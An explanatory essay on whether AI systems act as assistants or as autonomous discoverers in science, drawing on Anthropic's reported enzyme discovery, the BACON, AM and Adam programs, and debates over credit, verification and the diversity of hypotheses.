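# Assistant or autonomous discoverer: how to judge the part AI systems play in scientific discovery

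## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Automated scientific discovery is the use of computer programs to do some or all of the work of research, from choosing a question to reporting a result. Most current programs run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it and can now also write code, search databases and direct laboratory equipment. Some people call these systems assistants to the scientists who use them, while others say the systems make discoveries themselves. The two sides can disagree even when they accept the same facts. The argument began before language models, over programs such as BACON, which recovered known physical laws from tables of measurements.

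In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system has an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA (a reverse transcriptase), a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the human share as "only high-level direction from our scientists". The details come from Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). The scientists wrote one brief asking for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Claude agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions, and filed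 19 reports for people to review. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNAs, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, called the reported discovery a major advance because the AI had made it mostly on its own. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that described the same events but concluded that the agents had helped with laboratory grunt work and had not made a discovery.

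### Capability, autonomy and credit

"Did the AI discover it?" is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions: what the system can do (capability), how much it did without people making the scientific decisions (autonomy), and who deserves recognition for the result (credit).

The biologist Lucas Harrington's objection to Anthropic's announcement was about capability. In a widely shared post, he wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. He could accept that the AI worked unsupervised for all 21.5 hours and still hold this view. Autonomy varies independently of capability, since a program can run unattended for a week and return nothing of value, and a very strong model can work under close direction. *A Human-AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of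 Collective Behavior* (2026) describes a theorem that a researcher and a model developed together over a long exchange. It contrasts this with the May 2026 solution of Paul Erdős's planar unit-distance problem (how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart), where an AI system worked without such repeated human intervention.

Credit depends partly on facts outside the run. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern Anthropic announced. According to 张 (2026), in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, his group had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude during its work. Mestre had no evidence that Anthropic used any of it. Anthropic replied that it had not known of earlier work describing the same finding, that it does not train Claude on users'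 conversations, and that Claude's own contribution was to recognise the enzymes as part of a larger system. If Anthropic is right on every point, Mestre's team could still deserve credit for finding the pattern first, and the agents would have been no less autonomous. But if the unpublished material had reached the model, the claim of autonomy would also weaken, because people would have supplied part of the idea.

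### The stages of a study

It is easier to judge how much an AI system did without people if we divide research into stages: choosing a question, obtaining data, forming a hypothesis, designing a test, running it, interpreting the outcome, checking it, and reporting it. Real projects repeat stages and do them out of order, but the list still lets us say who did each one.

Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, from October 2025, describes a small dataset study by James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, and his colleagues. They gave a language-model system a published paper and its RNA data. The system found a pattern not explored in the paper, which was that in people who have COVID-19, certain immune cells more often swell when they die. The table gives hypothetical examples of how a person or a system could do each stage of such a study.

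| Stage | A person could | A system could |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Wonder how immune cells die during COVID-19 | Read the paper and pick out something its authors left unexamined |
| Obtaining data | Collect blood from patients and sequence the RNA | Download the data that others collected |
| Forming a hypothesis | Propose that one cell type swells before death more often in patients | Generate many candidate relationships and rank them |
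| Designing a test | Choose the marker genes and the comparison group | Write an analysis plan that makes the same choices |
| Running the test | Write and run the statistical code | Write and run the code, and repair it when it fails |
| Interpreting the outcome | Ask whether the gene activity means swelling or only sicker patients | Draft rival explanations and compare them with the literature |
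| Checking the result | Look at cells under a microscope | Repeat the analysis on a second dataset, or direct a robot to test cells |
| Reporting | Write the paper | Write the paper |

In Zou's actual case, people supplied the paper and the data, so the system could choose its topic only within limits they had set. "Obtaining data" deserves particular suspicion, because a system can download in seconds what took other people years to produce. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) makes this complaint about headlines like "AI scientist discovers X", which leave out the people who curated the data, ran the validating experiments and defined what to search for.

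The same list helps with the enzyme case. People chose the question, and the database already existed. The agents formed the hypothesis, designed and ran the computational search, and made a first interpretation. For checking, a second agent reviewed each task, then people reviewed the reports and did the laboratory work. Someone who thinks the discovery was noticing the pattern will credit the agents with it, while someone who thinks it is the explanation of what the enzyme does will say that nobody has made it yet. More detail about the run would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which stage counts as the discovery.

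In everyday use, people still lead most of the early stages of research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. When exploring directions, scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate, but when developing a specific research question, they typically brought the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. After about a third of requests, they followed up to clarify, check or revise the output. These are chat logs from one company's product, so they are weak evidence of what an agent could do if left alone for a day.

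### Agents, scaffolds, verifiers and benchmarks

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. A language-model agent acts repeatedly towards a goal. It runs code or searches the literature, then uses the result to choose its next action. The software around the model, called the scaffold, provides tools, memory, separate roles and repeated attempts. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), which describes a system for improving the ranking of search results, lists the parts of one scaffold: two layers of memory, a way of breaking work into tasks, a consensus procedure reserved for high-stakes decisions, and a single reward that the system can verify. Scaffolds complicate judgements of autonomy because people can write scientific decisions into them in advance. For example, a rule that a second agent must review every finding is part of the research method, even if nobody is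 present when the agents apply it.

A verifier is anything that shows the system whether a result is right or wrong, such as a proof checker, a simulator or a laboratory test. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that in mathematics and program search a system can check candidate solutions at negligible cost, often as soon as it generates them, while a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. This difference probably explains much about where AI systems have succeeded. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most recent AI-enabled discoveries have been in areas where verification is relatively fast.

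A research cycle is a closed loop when experimental results determine the system's next hypothesis and experiment. Zitnik writes that examples of the full cycle in biomedicine are still often anecdotal. A system that runs in a closed loop is not necessarily autonomous. In the search-ranking project, a human-designed change had improved results by 0.118%, and the system, working with a human scientist, added another 0.083%, about two-fifths of the combined gain. The researchers who built the loop describe it as human and machine collaboration, "not autonomous AI research".

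Data-driven discovery means finding and testing a hypothesis with datasets that already exist. Zou's study and the computational part of the enzyme search both fit that description. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Earlier science benchmarks mostly consisted of exam-style questions. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* mentions two of them, GPQA, which poses graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LAB-Bench, which tests tasks such as reading the literature and interpreting figures. A benchmark of data-driven discovery typically gives an agent a dataset and a question, then compares its finding with a reference answer, usually the result of a published study. Whoever built the test has already done the first two stages on the list.

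The names for whole systems are less settled. ICML's *AI for Science*, the description of a workshop at a machine-learning conference, notes that "AI Scientists" covers everything from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures for biologists to interpret and test, to Kosmos, which it says pursued questions without human guidance. The name therefore doesn't tell us whether a system is autonomous. Here, an AI scientist is any system meant to carry out several stages of research. It is an assistant if people choose the question, judge the result, or both, and a strong assistant is called a "co-scientist". It is an autonomous discoverer if it gets from a question to a checked result without people making the scientific decisions. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, sets a similar standard in the Scientific American article, where she says the system would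 have to decide which questions to answer, which experiments to run and which data to analyse.

The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), which favours the co-scientist model, considers the objection that human oversight may become nominal as systems improve, leaving "co-scientist" as a label for work that is effectively autonomous. A person who approves every report without reading it has not judged the result. It therefore matters what people decided, which a count of the people involved does not show.

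### Why "novel" and "useful" do not settle it

Judging only the output might seem to make all this unnecessary. In April 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists credited the company's new models with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (June 2025) responds to this claim by first explaining why discovery looks like a firmer test of a model than an exam it may have seen before or a painting that people judge by taste. A truly new prediction cannot come straight out of the training data, and an experiment can confirm it.

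Producing a correct new result is easy, because anyone can chain a few known facts together into a statement that nobody has written down. Finding one that is interesting and important is harder, and RAND observed that researchers judge this partly by their sense of beauty and by what is in vogue. In the enzyme case, Anthropic said that nobody had catalogued the pattern, while Mestre said that his team had already found it, so "novel" depends on whether the comparison is with published work or with everything that anyone knows. "Useful" may take decades to establish. Anthropic recalls in its announcement that CRISPR was first noticed as an unusual repeat sequence in bacterial DNA, and gene editing came later. Both words also describe the result rather than how independently the system worked. An assistant under close direction can help to produce something novel and useful, and an autonomous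 system can produce something trivial.

RAND doubted that an AI would deliver an incontrovertible demonstration "any time soon". In mathematics, the unit-distance result overturned that expectation in less than a year. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. RAND did foresee that such results would come first in pure mathematics, because a computer can check a proof.

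Its forecast of a "messy middle ground", with experts split over importance and credit hard to assign, has held up much better. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. People then argued over whether this was the result mathematicians cared most about. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also asked whether material he and his collaborators had entered into OpenAI's tools had helped to train the model, which OpenAI denied. RAND had also asked for a conceptual idea, beyond computation, that makes a person say "I get it now". People still disagree about whether AI has produced one. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Research*, the mathematician Terence Tao faults current AI proofs for lacking understanding.

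### What depends on the answer

Trust is the most immediate matter. If a scientist chose the test and examined the outcome, a reader can ask that scientist why, but if no person did, the reader has to rely on the verifier and the record of the run. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that a system should not gain scientific authority merely because it performs well on unrelated benchmarks. Companies' descriptions are a poor guide here because they change quickly. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (February 2026) presented Anthropic's agents as help with the unglamorous work between discoveries. Some months later, according to R&D World, one of the company's managers told an audience that Claude can "run the work, not help with it".

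Dividing research between people and AI systems creates a need for oversight, because somebody has to answer for the stages a system performs. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, holds that people who use these agents must supervise them, disclose what they contributed and answer for the research. He also argues that an agent cannot be an author, since nobody can hold it morally responsible, and he rejects calling it a "scientist". *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* separates credit from legal responsibility. It would give a system substantive credit where evidence shows that the system supplied the essential hypothesis, the decisive test and the central interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Applying that standard requires a detailed record of prompts, intermediate ideas and human interventions.

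*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that without a structured way to separate contributions, recognition and financial reward may become unfairly centralised. Disputes over credit already affect how scientists work. Mestre says he is giving up Claude entirely. 张 describes Sandra Laurentino, a reproductive biologist in Münster, who now uses AI only to check code for errors and first replaces her variable names with generic labels so that they reveal nothing about the experiment.

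Research funders also have to judge whether AI systems are assistants or autonomous discoverers, because the answer affects how they would spend their money. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, the Genesis Mission, a United States government programme for AI in science that draws on 17 national laboratories, grew to nearly 300 research projects in its first year. It aims to double the productivity and impact of the country's research within a decade. If the systems are assistants, much of that gain depends on having enough trained people to pose questions and check answers. Liao and colleagues note that speeding up some research tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. If the systems can carry out an inquiry by themselves, the scarce resources are more likely to be computing power and automated laboratories.

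## Early discovery programs and the first form of the dispute

From the late 1970s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow developed a series of programs called BACON. Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, wanted to show that scientific discovery is a kind of problem solving and needs no special faculty of genius. BACON's best-known result is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit.

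### How BACON finds Kepler's third law

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, set out the three rules that do most of the work:

- If two quantities increase together, define their ratio and examine its values.
- If one increases as the other decreases, define their product and examine its values.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

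BACON treats a quantity it has defined exactly like one that somebody measured, so the rules can apply again to their own results.

The table shows the steps for three planets. Distances are in astronomical units (the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1) and periods are in years. The distances are the ones Kepler got from the astronomer Tycho Brahe, as listed by Heeffer in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. The periods are modern values.

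| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 0.999 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P increase together, so the first rule defines the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the second rule multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the second rule applies again and multiplies them to get D³/P². The values of D³/P² agree to about one part in a thousand, so the third rule proposes the law that D³/P² is constant. No step uses the fact that the numbers describe planets.

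The original runs used other data. The first version, BACON.1, received distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27 for three invented planets, numbers its builders said they had made up to fit the law exactly. BACON.3 received realistic distances for six planets and, instead of periods, the angles between each planet and a fixed star as seen from the Sun. From these angles it calculated a slope, in effect the planet's angular speed around the Sun. The cube of the distance times the square of the slope came to about 0.97 for every planet.

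### What people had already done

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people do the hard part before programs like BACON start. In BACON's case, people had already chosen distance and period as the quantities to compare and removed everything else.

Kepler's history gives this objection some support. He wrote that he had spent seventeen years on Brahe's observations. He first thought of his third law in March 1618, rejected it after a faulty calculation, and came back to it in May. Heeffer argues that Kepler usually worked in the opposite direction from BACON, taking proportions from geometry and music and then checking them against the observations. For the third law this is partly conjecture, since Kepler never explained how he reached it.

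Heeffer also points out that the three invented planets fit a different formula, P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 3/5. A fourth planet at distance 16 would distinguish the two, because Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the rival formula gives 69. With only three planets, both formulas fit, and the program's rules select Kepler's law. Heeffer concludes that the builders set up the rules to find it. That conclusion seems hasty, because some quadratic formula passes through any three such points, and the same rules also recovered Galileo's law of falling bodies and Coulomb's law of electric force. The example does show that people had chosen which kinds of formula the program would favour.

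Heeffer's evidence about the law of refraction is more damaging. The law describes how light bends as it passes from one medium to another, and it relates the sines of two angles. BACON.4 had no rule for finding sines, so its builders told it to examine them. Three of the nine rows of input that Heeffer reproduces contain a sine greater than 1, which is impossible for any angle, so nobody can have measured those values.

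Simon's side answered that discovery is heuristic search. There are too many possible formulas to test one by one, so a scientist uses rules of thumb to decide which to try next, as a chess player does when choosing moves. A program can demonstrate this for one part of research without doing all of it. BACON's builders guessed that finding laws in data might take up only 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time.

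Qin and Simon looked for the same process in people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, they gave 14 people the planetary data without saying what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. This is good evidence that people can find a law by this sort of search. The result also supports the critics. If over a quarter of the participants could find the law once they had the right two columns, getting to those columns was probably a large part of Kepler's achievement.

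The complaint about chosen variables applies less well to the later versions. According to *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, that version could identify and ignore irrelevant variables. BACON.4 could even introduce a quantity that nobody had given it. Its builders had it study the mixing of two liquids at different temperatures. The liquids had names, such as "water" and "mercury", but no numbers to distinguish them. When the program changed the second liquid, three of the constants in its equations changed as well. It attached the values of one constant to the liquids as a new property.

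So far this was circular, since the property had to match the constant it came from. But the same values were also simply related to the other two constants, and they still worked when the first liquid changed. On this scale water has the value 1.0, ethyl alcohol 0.456 and mercury 0.0332. Physicists call the property specific heat. The program produced this concept itself, although people supplied the experiment and the names of the liquids.

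Langley and Zytkow counted a program's learning as discovery if no teacher had sorted the examples for it, and BACON meets that standard. However, people gave BACON the variables and suggested values to try, and it ran through every combination without adjusting the plan to what it found. Langley and Zytkow themselves called its ability to generate experiments "quite limited".

Żytkow's next program, FAHRENHEIT, removed part of that limit. After finding a law, it ran more simulated experiments to find where the law stopped holding. It kept doubling the size of its steps until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the gap to locate the boundary. For a small amount of water at 30° mixed with mercury, it found that the law held only if the mercury started between −18° and 142°. Outside that range the water would freeze or boil.

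### The 1989 exchange

Sociologists of science had a different reason to care about BACON. The "strong programme", associated with David Bloor, held that social causes help to explain scientists' beliefs, including the correct ones. In a 1989 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the philosopher Peter Slezak called scientific discovery by computer an "empirical refutation" of this programme. A computer has no career, colleagues or political interests. If it reaches the same law as Kepler from the same data, it is hard to see why those things should be needed to explain the discovery.

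Thagard (1993), in *Societies of Minds*, reads Slezak as leaving room for sociological explanations of science and rejecting only the idea that they could explain everything. Some sociologists had taken sweeping positions. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, for example, had proposed a ten-year moratorium on explaining science by how scientists think.

The sociologist Harry Collins replied in the same volume with a dilemma, in *Computers and the sociology of scientific knowledge* (Collins, 1989). Grinnell College's course page *Computational Creativity* quotes the central passage. If people filter the data before the program receives it, the machine "is not really isolated from society at all", because their choices have settled the result in advance. If nobody filters the data, the program may well arrive at different laws from the ones scientists accepted. Collins presumed that BACON worked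 in the first way but had not examined the program to check.

Heeffer's later work supplies evidence for both halves. The impossible sines show that Collins guessed correctly about at least one run. To see what unfiltered historical data would have produced, Heeffer used the refraction tables that the astronomer Ptolemy compiled in the second century, which remained the main authority for many centuries. In the table for light passing from air into water, successive ten-degree increases in incidence add 8 degrees, then 7.5, then 7 to the angle of refraction, with each step half a degree smaller than the last. A simple quadratic formula, different from the law of refraction, fits every entry perfectly.

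Heeffer's explanation is that the numbers in Ptolemy's table had been smoothed to follow an arithmetical pattern, a custom that went back to Babylonian astronomy. An early version of BACON.5 included a curve-fitting routine that should have found the quadratic this smoothing produced. That is a fairly safe prediction, but Heeffer fitted the curve with other software and did not run BACON itself.

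Collins's reply is much stronger against the claim that BACON worked alone than as a defence of the strong programme as a whole. Slezak's argument required BACON to work independently of people from the raw observations onwards, but it did so only once it had been given a prepared table. Still, the fact that people chose BACON's inputs does not show that their social position explains why D³/P² is constant.

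Thagard suggested treating a scientific community as a network of computers, in which each scientist processes information and depends on what others send. This leaves room for both kinds of explanation, and it resembles the later view that a discovery belongs to a whole group of people and machines. The title of a comment on Simon's project, *Heuristic computer-assisted, not computerized* (1992), gives the simplest alternative to Slezak's description.

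### AM, and the human work inside a program

Pure mathematics might seem to escape Collins's dilemma, because it has no observations to filter. Douglas Lenat's program AM, from the 1970s, started with about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality. It made new ones by specialising, generalising and combining them, and used rules of thumb to choose which to pursue. According to Langley and Zytkow, it reached multiplication, the natural numbers and prime numbers. It also reached unique factorisation, the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. AM stated this as a regularity without proving it.

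Lenat supplied AM's starting concepts, the ways of combining them and the rules for what counts as interesting. In their 1984 article *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. This obscurity is a serious problem for any claim about who made the discoveries, because a reader who cannot tell which rule led to prime numbers cannot know whether the program found the concept or Lenat had unintentionally written in the steps that led to it.

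*Scientific Discovery as Heuristic Search* (1976), a draft from the AM work, proposed extending the method to any hard empirical science "which can be simulated inside the machine". That condition excludes most of biology, which depends on observing the world outside the machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that the field has still not solved the problem AM addressed, of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

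Langley, a co-author of BACON, later saw the dispute differently and described successful discovery programs as what would now be called assistants. In a review published in 2000, he recorded what people did in computer-aided discoveries that had produced new scientific knowledge. Developers and users had formulated the problem, chosen how to represent it, prepared the data, adjusted the algorithm, and filtered and interpreted the output. Critics had used such interventions to belittle the programs, but Langley recommended them as the best way to use discovery software and wanted future systems to support them explicitly.

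### Adam, a program with a laboratory

BACON and AM had no laboratory. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Żytkow and his colleagues were the first to have an AI system control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. Adam, which Ross King and his colleagues described in 2009, used laboratory robots to test hypotheses it had formed itself. It studied "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast, which biologists believed the yeast had although nobody knew which genes produced them.

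In that survey, King also describes how Adam worked. Adam stored existing biological knowledge and a set of competing hypotheses in logical form. It chose experiments that would help to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, interpreted the measurements and revised the probability of each hypothesis, all in a closed loop. The experiments compared how yeast strains grew when particular genes were missing. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 of the orphan enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence.

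These results were new to science, whereas Kepler's law and prime numbers were already known when BACON and AM reached them. The record was also much better than AM's. The paper's abstract, quoted in MindBlog (2009), describes a formal account of the research with over 10,000 units nested 10 levels deep, linked to 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth. Anyone who doubts the machine's contribution can trace a conclusion back through the record, which Ritchie and Hanna had found difficult to do with AM.

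People still chose yeast and the question of orphan enzymes, provided the model of yeast metabolism and the strain collection, and decided what form a hypothesis could take. They also repeated key experiments by hand to confirm Adam's conclusions. These checks do not make Adam's run less autonomous, since scientists check one another's work too. The choice of question and the fixed form of the hypotheses are more important limits. Adam could test whether a particular gene encodes an enzyme, but it had no way to judge whether another feature of yeast was more interesting.

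King, who built Adam and continues this line of work at Chalmers University in Sweden, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. He has a stake in that description, but the steps he lists are not in dispute. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that Adam "actually did science" in a narrow field, but presents it as unresolved whether such a system is making discoveries or only carrying out a well-specified protocol.

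## The view that AI systems are assistants

Langley wanted discovery programs that people would work with, and many researchers now hold the same view of language-model agents. Harshit Bisht, N. M. Anoop Krishnan and three colleagues in Delhi and Jena give the most detailed defence of this view in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They accept that agents are already useful co-scientists, but deny that current agents can carry out a whole inquiry in the natural sciences. They think larger models and better scaffolds will not be enough, because the obstacles come from how developers train and use the systems.

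Bisht and colleagues do not apply this argument to mathematics, where a proof checker accepts a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. They do not dispute claims of autonomy in fields like this, but they think the obstacles grow as finding out that an idea is wrong becomes slower and more expensive.

Their main example is the search for a solid battery electrolyte, the material that carries ions between a battery's two electrodes. Most lithium batteries use a liquid one. A solid replacement must conduct lithium ions well and stay chemically stable, and researchers do not fully understand how ions move through such solids. No single, easily computed number covers everything a working battery needs.

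### People choose the problem

MatterGen, an AI model, can generate candidate materials to target whatever property its user specifies. For an electrolyte, the user might ask for high conductivity, stability where the material touches the electrodes, or ease of manufacture. Somebody other than MatterGen has to judge which of these is holding solid-state batteries back, and the answer depends partly on what equipment is available to test the candidates.

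Bisht and colleagues add that AI can distort people's judgement. They call this the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and come to treat everything else as unimportant. A battery project might pursue conductivity because it is easy to measure, and neglect whether anyone could recycle the result.

People who hold this view cite a study of 41.3 million papers that Qianyue Hao and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics scientists collectively studied, and a 22% fall in their engagement with one another's work.

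The narrowing of topics is fairly small, and some of the difference in output may come from which scientists take up AI. The study is also about people's choices, so it does not show how well an agent would choose a problem.

In Stanford Report's *Agentic AI in biomedical research* (2026), James Zou, who led the COVID-19 study, says that an AI agent is already the lead researcher on some projects. It comes up with the idea, analyses the data and writes the paper, with some human supervision. According to Edison Scientific's *expanding kosmos data access capabilities*, the company's AI scientist, Kosmos, can now find and download public datasets that suit a research objective, which the user still provides. Bisht and colleagues are right that people usually choose the problem, but this does not show that agents cannot.

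### What published papers leave out

Language models learn about science largely from published papers, which leave out much of what experienced researchers know. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which researchers pick up through practice and rarely write down, such as which reagents vary between suppliers or when a curve has the wrong shape. Some recipes for garnet-type electrolytes, for example, regularly produce unwanted compounds that the published protocols do not mention. Papers also leave out most failures. Several groups may have tried a family of materials and abandoned it without publishing their results, and a model that has read only the literature could still recommend it.

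The studies that Bisht and colleagues cite suggest that failed experiments are very useful for training models. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses, and its suggestions for making new vanadium selenite compounds worked better than those of experienced chemists. When Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues skewed a set of chemical reactions towards successes, as the published record is skewed, the correlation between a model's predictions and the real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

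Bisht and colleagues also expect a model trained on the literature to reject results that contradict it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which no crystal could produce according to the accepted theory. He had found quasicrystals, and he won a Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern. A model might well have done so, but other scientists were also hostile to the finding for years.

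A small test suggests that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. They gave agents the records that existed at the time and asked for the next step. They marked each answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

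However, one-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge. On these tasks, they mostly failed to recognize which knowledge mattered, and giving them more laboratory notes might not fix that. Each agent had only one attempt at each task, and a laboratory's decision is not always the best one available.

Ross King, who built Adam, does see a gap in practical knowledge. According to 张, King thinks AI-written protocols look complete but are often unreliable, and he compares using one to an inexperienced cook following a soufflé recipe. In a July 2026 test, the AI system Biomni planned a whole gene-editing experiment, including how to check that the new DNA had been inserted, but a person would still have had to carry it out. Another system, LabOS, watches bench work through smart glasses and warns the scientist when an experiment goes off course. Bisht and colleagues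 themselves suggest training models on annotated videos of laboratory work, so AI systems may soon be able to learn tacit knowledge.

### Whether models have the same ideas

After learning from text, most language models go through preference training, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues showed that this reduces the variety of a model's answers. Bisht and colleagues think preference training is wrong for a system that proposes hypotheses, because the people comparing answers will tend to favour ideas that fit what their field already believes.

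They tested how similar models' hypotheses are, using 12 models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, and 102 papers, 50 from a workshop on AI for materials and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. In one task, a model read a summary of a paper's experiments and inferred the hypothesis being tested. This task has a right answer, so the models should agree. In the other, the model read the whole paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it. Each model did both tasks ten times for every paper, producing 24,480 hypotheses.

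The researchers compared hypotheses with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. When the models were working out the original hypothesis, the average similarity between hypotheses from different providers' models was 0.77 for the materials papers and 0.81 for the biology papers.

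They also used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set contains. For *n* hypotheses, the score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of the *n*-by-*n* table of similarities divided by *n*, and add up to 1. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10.

The table shows the results for new hypotheses.

| Measure | Materials papers | Biology papers |
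|---|---|---|
| Similarity within one model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity between providers, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Similarity between hypotheses about different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Distinct ideas in ten hypotheses from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Distinct ideas in one hypothesis from each of ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Distinct ideas in ten hypotheses about ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

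Asking a different company's model therefore adds little more variety than asking the same model again. The Vendi score is calculated from the same similarities, so it adds little independent evidence. If every pair among ten hypotheses had a similarity of 0.64, the score would be about 3.8, close to the 3.6 that the researchers found. The score is useful mainly because its unit is more intuitive.

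The experiment had no human baseline, which limits what it can show about whether AI systems are assistants or discoverers. Any two hypotheses about the same paper share its subject and much of its vocabulary, so they will look fairly similar whoever writes them. Nobody yet knows how specialists would score. If ten specialists read one of the materials papers and their hypotheses also scored 3.6, the lack of variety would come from the task. If their hypotheses scored 5, that would be good evidence that models have a narrower range of ideas than scientists do.

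The instructions probably also reduced the variety. Bisht and colleagues asked for one sentence based on a gap or open question identified in the paper, and never asked a model for ten different ideas. They also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so the similarity could come from the text that all the models learned from. They say only that it is "consistent with" an effect of preference training.

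They do cite one comparison with people, on a test of how well someone can reach unrelated concepts. Leading models scored below the average of the top half of human participants, but a model could score below that level and still beat the average person.

### Physical tests are slow and need interpreting

A materials scientist can use density functional theory, a calculation method based on quantum mechanics, to estimate roughly whether an electrolyte would be stable. The calculation takes hours, but making the material can take months, and the scientist then has to interpret the measurements. An impedance spectrum, for example, records how a sample responds to alternating current. It combines the resistance of the crystals, of the boundaries between them and of the contacts with the electrodes, and separating these takes experience.

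Suppose the sample conducts much less well than the simulation predicted. The material might be poor, the sample might have a flaw, or the simulation might have left something out. Bisht and colleagues worry that a system with a fixed goal, such as making simulation and experiment agree, would drop the material when it should improve the simulation instead. They also cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that agents often ignored evidence and seldom revised their conclusions when a result contradicted them.

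Such problems have occurred in practice. GNoME, an AI system for finding stable crystals, predicted 2.2 million structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined its proposals and found that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no practical use. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory where an AI agent interprets results and proposes the next experiments. The A-Lab team corrected its 2023 *Nature* paper after outside researchers raised questions.

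Still, Bisht and colleagues go too far when they say that current agents have "no mechanism" for using physical results to revise the models behind their predictions. Adam, which was not a language-model agent, revised its hypotheses after its own yeast experiments in 2009. In *No. 023*, Torres (2026) summarises a Google paper in which the agent system Co-Scientist completed full research cycles in three fields and operated laboratory equipment.

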